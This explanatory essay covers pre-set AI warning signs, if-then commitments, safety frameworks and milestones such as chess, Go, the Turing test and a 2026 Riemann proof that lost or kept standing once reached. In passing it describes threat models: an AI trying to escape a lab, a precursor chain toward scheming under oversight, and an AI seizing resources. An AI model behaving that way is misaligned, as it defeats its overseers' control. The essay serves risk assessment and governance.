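# Specifying in advance which AI capability milestones should count as warning signs

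## What is a warning sign, and why name one in advance?

In AI safety, a warning sign is an observable capability of an AI system that people have agreed in advance to treat as a reason to act before any harm occurs. Examples include the ability to coach a novice through making a pathogen and the ability to do the work of AI researchers. Choosing these signs early is appealing because people often stop finding a capability alarming once an AI system has it, and by then they disagree about whether anything needs doing.

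In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review about how people would know that superintelligence was close. He named four "canaries", after the birds that miners once carried to detect bad air: AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. To illustrate the last, he described telling Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag, to which Alexa had no answer. He wrote that an Alexa capable of "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic" would be a canary. Chatbots now routinely hold such dialogues. An AI safety explainer, *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that many people had expected to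 signal the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Machines managed them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

### The parts of a specification

Some problems with Etzioni's fourth canary were visible at the time. He did not say how long the dialogue should be or who would judge it. He also thought that once a canary collapsed, there would be ample time to design off-switches and decide which lines AI should not cross, but he did not say who should do this.

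A complete specification has three parts: a claim, a measure and a response. The claim is that a system with a given capability poses a certain danger or soon will. The capability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, is usually something nobody can observe directly, which psychologists call a construct. The measure is the test, survey or statistic that stands in for the construct, together with the score that counts as reaching the threshold, the level of capability at which a response is due. The response is a safeguard, a restriction or a halt, with someone responsible for it. A claim and a measure without a response are only a benchmark. If the measure is missing, people can argue about whether the threshold has been reached. Even with all three parts, the measure may be a poor guide to the construct, which is the problem of construct validity.

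A warning shot, unlike a warning sign, is a harmful or nearly harmful event that alerts people to a larger danger. The same explainer gives the example of an AI system trying to break out of a lab. Testers can schedule a search for a warning sign, but they can't schedule a warning shot, and someone may already have been harmed when one occurs.

### If-then commitments

The most developed attempt to join the three parts is the if-then commitment, a promise to adopt a stated safeguard or restriction if a stated capability appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, works through an example. The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the notes, Karnofsky roughly defines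 this person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and says a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model.

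People who expect a capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can both agree to require safeguards if it appears. The first group expects to get those safeguards soon, while the second expects the agreement to require little more than some testing.

This capability is hard to measure. Ideally, testers would give a group of amateurs the model and basic equipment, tell them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Since nobody can run that experiment, the primer describes progressively weaker substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. A human expert could play the part of the AI over a chat channel, which would show at which steps advice helps most. Or testers could ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is easier and was how most testing was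 done in 2024. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from having the dangerous capability, but one that does well may or may not be close, so the primer suggests leaving a buffer by triggering the response when tests indicate that the capability is near.

In a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky considered what happens once models do well on the easy tests. Their high scores no longer reassure anyone but don't yet prove danger, and vague wording leaves room to dispute what a harder test should contain. He proposed writing down "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability in the real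 world, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argued that people should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act accordingly. This settles in advance who has to prove what, which people otherwise dispute once a result is in.

The same paper gives criteria for which capabilities to treat this way. The capability should be one that could arrive fairly soon, with a plausible account of how it leads to harm and a description precise enough to guide the design of a limit eval. The potential damage should be very large, meaning either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be difficult to put in place, because a developer can apply a quick, cheap fix as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without an elaborate conditional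 promise.

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes a set of such commitments. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), the company defines in advance the conditions under which continuing without extra protection could be too dangerous, and commits to reducing the risk or stopping if those conditions arise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul sixteen companies promised to produce something similar. The early frameworks were loosely worded. OpenAI's referred to a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training, and reasonable people can disagree about what is meaningful. The British government had recommended a stricter standard, under which several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model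 had met the threshold. Etzioni's canary and much of the wording in those first frameworks would fail that standard.

### Why the date matters

Scientists face a version of this problem. A researcher who has already seen the data can nearly always find a hypothesis that fits, then write the paper as though the hypothesis came first. Readers cannot tell which came first. To prevent this, researchers can preregister a study by filing a dated record of the prediction, the measure and the rule for interpreting the result before they collect any data. Suppose a psychologist registers the prediction that a memory exercise will raise scores on a particular test after four weeks. The scores stay flat, but the older participants improve on a different test. She can still report that improvement, and it may be real, but anyone who checks the record will see that she had not predicted it. How much preregistration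 changes researchers' behavior is an empirical question, but its logic applies fairly directly to AI.

The psychologist registers what she expects to find, while a developer that sets a threshold need not expect any particular result. The developer records what a result would mean if it occurred. *Agreement on AGI canary signals* (2023), a blog post about a survey on the transition to AGI, explains this in terms of falsifiability: a person who names a canary is saying that they do not expect the event but would have to rethink their view if it happened. Without that statement, a person can interpret any news as consistent with their view of the future.

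### Fire alarms

Well before any company had a framework, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event short of AGI itself would be a warning sign people could agree on. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that the students who had company were afraid of looking foolish and mistook this fear for doubt about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people moving because it creates common knowledge.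 Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

Yudkowsky thinks AI would produce plenty of warning signs, but that people could always dispute what they meant. Even insiders misjudge how near a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These anecdotes were picked because they fit, and an exchange at a conference is more telling. Most of a panel of prominent AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, but the panel had almost nothing specific to say about the near future. When Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years, there was a silence before two of them answered tentatively.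 One named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Within months results had reached about 70 percent, closer to that score but still below it.

Grace (2021) accepted much of this but disputed the part about alarms. Real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat among actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals, although Grace was unsure how well supported that explanation is. Her larger point was that societies usually come to take a danger seriously without any single signal. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment early, which lowers the risk for the rest. Fear of looking silly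 slows this process but does not stop it.

Later events fit parts of both accounts. No milestone has produced general agreement that the moment has come. But concern did build. According to Karnofsky, interest in AI's risks surged after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and the first discussion of pre-set thresholds followed within about a year. Yudkowsky was also writing about a very broad question, how near AGI is. It should be easier to agree on what would show that a model can help someone make a particular weapon.

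Grace also suggested that an alarm may help because it gives people who already wanted to be cautious some evidence to point to that doesn't rest on their own judgment. A threshold written down years earlier, with a test attached, could do the same for an employee or a regulator who would otherwise have to speak up and say that the danger looks serious. Real fire alarms also had to be designed and installed, and one reader commented beneath Yudkowsky's essay that people react to them partly because they practiced fire drills at school.

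### Canaries and precursors

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) complained that surveys asking experts when AGI will arrive don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. They proposed that experts instead list the milestones on the way to some event, such as AI that undermines democracy or AI that matches people at every task, and then draw a graph showing which milestones depend on which. The milestones that many others depend on become the canaries, or warning signs. They reasoned that progress tends to depend on a few enabling advances, as when stochastic gradient descent, a way of training neural networks, arguably made fast gains in image recognition and translation possible. The canaries can only be as good as the graph, which is based on expert opinion. Cremer and Whittlestone envisioned public deliberation as the response to a canary,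 giving citizens time to debate a technology before it was in use.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, work backwards from a particular danger. They ask which smaller abilities a model must have before it can have the dangerous one, and call these precursory capabilities. They give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be a locksmith, which takes precision and skill with tools, and before any of that must be able to see or feel the vault. For scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share, the chain begins with a model's ability to reason about itself, continues through reasoning about human oversight, and ends with pursuing goals covertly under strong oversight. Under their proposal, developers would report each step to a government AI safety institute when they first detected it, so the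 institute would learn of the early steps well before a model reached the last one.

If a precursor really is necessary, a simple test showing that a model lacks it also rules out the dangerous capability. Finding the precursor proves much less, because a model can have it and still lack the dangerous capability. It is also easy to think a precursor is necessary when it isn't. A thief with explosives doesn't need to pick locks, and an AI system may likewise reach a result by a route that the people who listed the precursors did not think of.

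### Two ways to fail

A warning sign can fail to fire when the danger arrives, perhaps because testers did not get the model's best performance out of it or because the harm came through a capability that nobody had listed. The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges that the risks now getting attention may turn out not to be the important ones. A sign that fires too late is little more useful. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* objected that AI able to do everything a doctor does would already be close to human level, so the lead time between the warning and the danger could be too short for work that might take many years.

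The other failure is that a warning sign appears and people explain it away. They may have good reasons, because a test can turn out to be easier than anyone thought, but good reasons are hard to tell from bad ones when people give them only after seeing the result. Warning shots have the same weakness. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even an event that might once have united a country could now be "reframed, dismissed, or drowned in noise". *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, imagines in hindsight the commitment that a careful person would have written in 2020, finds that AI models have met or nearly met every condition, and concludes that companies should pause. A footnote notes that a model technically fell short on one condition. The exercise is a fair appeal to conscience, but the author chose the conditions knowing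 which ones models had reached, and nobody who disagrees with the conclusion ever agreed to them.

Warning signs that come early enough to act on tend to be easier to dismiss. A model will probably cross a low threshold on an easy test, such as a virology quiz, while there is still time to act, but critics can then say, often correctly, that answering questions is a long way from growing a virus. A trial in which amateurs complete real laboratory work with a model's help is much harder to dismiss, but it takes months to run, and the model may already be in public use by the time the result is clear.

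## Which milestones lost their standing once machines reached them?

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published one of the first detailed accounts of how to program a computer to play chess. He observed that people generally thought skillful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". Once such a machine existed, many people chose the narrower meaning. Deni Ellis Béchard's Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how chess mattered less in discussions of intelligence after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, and how the Turing test later came to matter less too.

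Accounts like this rarely show that any particular person changed position. Someone reclassifies a milestone when they declare, after a machine reaches it, that it does not show what they had said it would. A researcher who said that chess requires thought and dropped the idea once a computer won has done this, but a colleague who never believed the claim and was unimpressed by the win has not. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who said what, and when.

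### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, AI pioneers with a chess program of their own, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." The same year, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that strong would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

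In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It searched about 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, and it could do nothing but play chess. In February 1996, when Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in an earlier match that it went on to lose, Hofstadter had told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he thought a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as people can fly without flapping wings. After the 1997 match the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite. Denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess, he wrote, is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap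 its wings.

Hofstadter offers a clear example of reclassification. After his published prediction about chess failed, he kept his idea of what thinking is, but stopped treating chess as a sign of it and said so.

### Go

Attention moved to the board game Go almost at once. In July 1997 the science writer George Johnson wrote in the New York Times that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was beginning to match real intelligence. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that such a victory might take a hundred years. Deep Blue's method offered little help because a Go player has around 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write rules that would score a Go position.

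Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in March 2016. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. Its developers trained it on human games and then had it play against itself. This answered the common complaint that people had written Deep Blue's knowledge in by hand.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and was the best-known skeptic of 2016, was still not persuaded that true AI was close. He wrote that month that most human and animal learning happens without rewards or labeled examples, and that nobody yet knew how to make machines learn that way. He had been saying this before the match, and he had never endorsed the newspaper's 1997 sign, which had now appeared.

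### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012 to replace the Turing test, which they thought rewarded trickery. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big, and the machine must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People find such questions trivial. The researchers tried to choose examples that a program could not answer from statistics about which words occur together, and they argued that a machine that did well would very probably be showing behavior that people would call thinking in a human. Etzioni borrowed their best-known example when he complained to Alexa about his trophy and his carry-on bag.

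At a contest in 2016 the best program scored 58 percent, when guessing would have scored about 50. By 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had reached 90 percent by further training a language model on a large set of similar puzzles. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the test's three designers, then changed their view of what passing it showed. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), they and three other researchers, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, accepted that machines had beaten the test. They concluded that it had been a poor measure of common sense, because models could answer the questions without being able to reason reliably about everyday situations.

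### The Turing test

In the game Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing separately predicted that around the year 2000, judges would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often treat those figures as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing did not offer them as one. Researchers have had to choose their own, and the choice can decide the result. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), participants talked for five minutes with either a human or an AI. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real humans to be human 67 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass of the two-player version, but GPT-4 would have failed if the pass mark had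 been the human score.

The better-known trial came a year later. Jones and Bergen (2025) preregistered the study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and used the three-party format, in which a judge talks to a person and an AI side by side and must choose which one is human. If judges cannot tell the two apart, they should choose the AI half the time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online survey platform took part, randomly assigned as judges or human conversation partners. Conversations lasted five minutes. Some models got only a short instruction saying that they were in a Turing test. Others also got a persona, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

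| System | Instruction | Share of games in which judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over the real person nearly three times out of four. They chose LLaMa 56 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from an even split. In a later round with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time.

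Other trials had more mixed results. *Who are you?* describes one in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot. They were right in 68 percent of games, but in only 60 percent when the partner was a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) points out that the successful trials had used English, American participants and an elaborate prompt written by researchers. It reports that a model has since passed in Finnish too, a language with much less training text. But in a version played among rock climbers, a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about how climbing feels physically.

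Béchard remarks that GPT-4.5's pass "barely made the news." The researchers also changed their account of the test. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it began as a way to ask whether machines could rival human intelligence, but "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." The judges had mostly made small talk and tended to take typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. Bergen's reading predates the 73 percent result, since the 2024 paper had already found that style and social or emotional cues mattered more to passing than traditional notions of intelligence.

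### Mathematics in 2026

Famous open problems in mathematics lasted longer as milestones. The best known was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao explained why his colleagues prized such problems. He said they were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or else a new connection between distant areas.

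In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled a fairly well-known Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

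On September 11, three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, released a joint declaration. Tao (2026) posted the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding, and that solving a famous problem had been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods." Together, these statements mean that a solution used to be reliable evidence of understanding because a person had to understand something to find it, and that it stops being reliable evidence when a machine finds it.

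The declaration's signatories said that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They objected to AI companies using those problems as benchmarks, which they thought would harm mathematics, and to rushed announcements and missing credit. So the declaration lowers the value of a solved problem to mathematicians, but it doesn't lower estimates of what AI can do.

The idea that mathematics is about understanding is much older than these results. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces it to the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. Thurston was partly responding to an earlier machine success, the 1976 proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken that four colors are enough for any map. The proof used a long computer calculation, and many colleagues were unhappy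 with it. Thurston thought that few of them doubted it, and that they wanted to understand why the theorem was true. More recently, in April 2026, Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that mathematicians might lose direct experience of understanding. In June, Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, called expanding human understanding the discipline's primary goal.

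Mathematicians had never all agreed on this, however. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, says that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, had described this spectrum 25 years earlier in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, and did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but adds that mathematical institutions had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published. The medallists therefore did not invent their view in September as an excuse. But the profession had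 often acted as though results were what counted, and 25 of its leading members jointly said otherwise only when prompted by the machines' success.

The Riemann proof fits Tao's remark from March only in part, because the hypothesis is proved but it is not yet clear whether the proof brought the new mathematics he expected. Alpöge released no version that a person could read. His attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it a "travesty of slop," according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Williams judges that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains new ideas of the kind mathematicians hoped for.

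Yudkowsky, whose essay on fire alarms had predicted that no such event would produce agreement, wrote that day that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the canary for dangerously advanced AI. That description is generous. The usual reference is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal can go wrong with an AI that is told to work on the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom did not propose the proof as a test of danger or attach a response to it. Williams notes that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Because people had never agreed on what a proof would mean, they could interpret it as a sign of danger or not.

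### Where the "AI effect" comes from

Researchers had complained about this pattern, now called the "AI effect," long before most of these events. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, many critics said it wasn't thinking.

The most quoted version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Many people credit it to Hofstadter, but he printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as Tesler's Theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later wrote in his résumé that people had misquoted him, and that he had said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." His wording is about how people define intelligence rather than what they call AI, and it fits Hofstadter's own change of mind about chess.

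John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, supposedly said that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) dates the remark to the 1970s. The usual source is a tribute the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer published after McCarthy died in 2011, so the wording comes from a recollection decades later. Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Wired in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation.

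Tesler, McCarthy and Brooks were all computer scientists, and McCarthy and Brooks were talking about the credit their own field received. McCarthy's remark is about what gets called AI. If people stop calling a route planner AI, we learn little about whether anyone once thought route planning would be a sign of something larger.

### Experiments on the effect

The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested a related idea in *The AI Effect*, a 2023 paper with five studies and 5,111 participants. They first sorted human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as using language or logic, and those people think are distinctively human, such as having a personality or holding beliefs. In the main test, as described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read one about the remarkable attributes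 of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

This experiment is good evidence that news about AI can shift what people value in themselves, at least while they fill in a questionnaire. It is weaker evidence about milestones, because no participant had said beforehand what a machine's success would prove, so none had a position to abandon. Participants could also rate morality more highly without deciding that logic never mattered. A more direct test would ask people what they would conclude if a machine achieved some feat, and ask them again after it had.

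Something similar happens with art. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports a preregistered experiment in which participants who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI when they later rated a human-made one. Critics in online art forums and professional reviews also stressed such criteria more after ChatGPT's release. But people do not always defend human uniqueness. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist pilyoung describes research in which exposure to ChatGPT made participants doubt that the human mind is unique in what it can do, or even in its capacity to feel.

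### Critics who spoke first and milestones that counted

The familiar list of fallen milestones leaves out the critics who rejected them before machines reached them. Jones and Bergen cite several of the Turing test's many early critics. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson objected that imitating one human performance shows little about the rest of what people do. John Searle argued in 1980 that a person could follow written rules for producing Chinese replies without understanding any Chinese. A year later Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass the test with no intelligence at all, because it stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that the test was harming AI research. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) thinks most of the common criticisms are unfair to Turing and traces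 them largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA. Those criticisms were decades old when GPT-4.5 passed the test. Chess was also doubted early, as when the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1993 compared a computer's beating a grandmaster to a bulldozer's winning at weightlifting.

In mathematics, demands made by different people can easily look like a single demand that grew once a machine met it. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a mathematician refused to trust any proof from a language model that she could not verify herself, and recommended software that checks proofs. Alpöge's proof came in a form that such software can check. On the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians would be satisfied only once they could explain and reconstruct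 the ideas for themselves. He and the mathematician had different concerns, and he was not playing down the result.

Some milestones did change minds. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavor. Gowers, whose Cambridge group studies how people prove theorems so that computers can be taught to do the same, writes that one of the main motivations for that work has disappeared. Hofstadter, who had stopped treating chess as a sign of thought in 1996, said in a 2023 interview that AI's successes, from chess through Go to language models, had shaken his deepest beliefs, and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity.

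AlphaGo had its largest effect in China. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called its victories the country's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into the space race. In July 2017, two months after the program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

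## When is it right to downgrade a milestone?

When Hofstadter stopped treating chess as a sign of thought, he may have been correcting a mistake. A person who plays chess very well must have learned it, and learning it takes abilities that are useful elsewhere, such as planning ahead and studying past errors. Deep Blue did not need most of those abilities because it could search so many positions. Its win would have been a good sign of general ability only if a machine had to reach that level the way people do.

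### Learning and motive

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the Google researcher François Chollet argued that people who complain about the AI effect confuse intelligence with its products. The intelligence behind a chess program, he wrote, belonged to its engineers. Developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or adding training data, but neither makes the system better at anything else. He concluded that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn many unfamiliar ones.

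Chollet had evidence for this besides the machines' victories. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a person with that much skill would have coped with a new character at once.

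There is also some support for the view that reclassification is often driven by motivated reasoning. Hofstadter, who had made such a revision himself, has argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to preserve humanity's distinction, according to Scientific American. In Santoro and Monin's experiments, reading about AI led people to value distinctively human traits more, which also supports this view.

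Other people have reasons to inflate a milestone. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, a claim that a panel of experts must verify. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there," and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

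It is more useful to examine a person's explanation for downgrading a milestone than their motives, because motives are hard to observe and a person with a bad motive can still be right. *Summits and Goalposts* uses the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between revisions to a theory that predict something new and revisions that only fit what is already known. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centered universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which fitted the old observations but predicted nothing new. The claim that a machine passed a test by memorizing similar questions is like the proposal of an unseen planet, because testers can write unfamiliar questions and see whether the machine's score falls, whereas saying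 only that the machine doesn't really understand gives them nothing to check.

### The number in dispute

Suppose that before a test people think there is a 1 in 10 chance that a system has general ability, which is odds of 1 to 9. They also think that a system with general ability would pass 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a pass:

odds after = odds before × (chance of passing with general ability ÷ chance of passing without it)

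Suppose a system has a 10 percent probability of general ability before a test, which is odds of 1:9, and that a system with general ability would pass 90 percent of the time. If a system without it would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The odds become 9:9, and the probability of general ability rises to 50 percent. But if a system without general ability would pass 60 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability to about 14 percent.

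| Chance of passing without general ability | How likely a pass looked beforehand | Probability of general ability after a pass | Probability of general ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 63% | 14% | 3% |

The people represented by the two rows may disagree only about the figure in the first column. They need to state that figure before seeing the result, because otherwise each can pick a value that supports the conclusion they prefer.

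Few people write such a figure down, but it can be inferred from their forecasts. Anyone who really believed the 60 percent figure should have thought a pass more likely than not. A critic who predicted that no machine would pass soon, and then called the pass unimpressive, has probably changed the figure. This check is imperfect, because the critic may only have misjudged how soon anyone would bother to build the machine.

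A failure is strong evidence against general ability on both rows, since a system that had it would nearly always pass. So it is consistent to treat failure as near proof that general ability is absent and success as weak evidence that it is present. A person can also legitimately raise the figure after the result if they have learned something else, such as how the machine did it. Deep Blue's engineers could explain their program, but nobody can yet explain a large language model's method that way from its weights, so a claim about its method needs support from further tests.

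### ARC-AGI as a worked case

Chollet's 2019 paper proposed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that he hoped a machine without general ability would find very hard. Each task shows about three pairs of small colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and Chollet kept some of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill rather than how much skill it already has.

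He also wrote that a program that solved the test at human level could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, and that its scope would be close to that of human cognition. He called this highly speculative and compared it with earlier hopes for chess. He warned that the test might have shortcuts, and that nobody had shown that scores on it predicted anything else.

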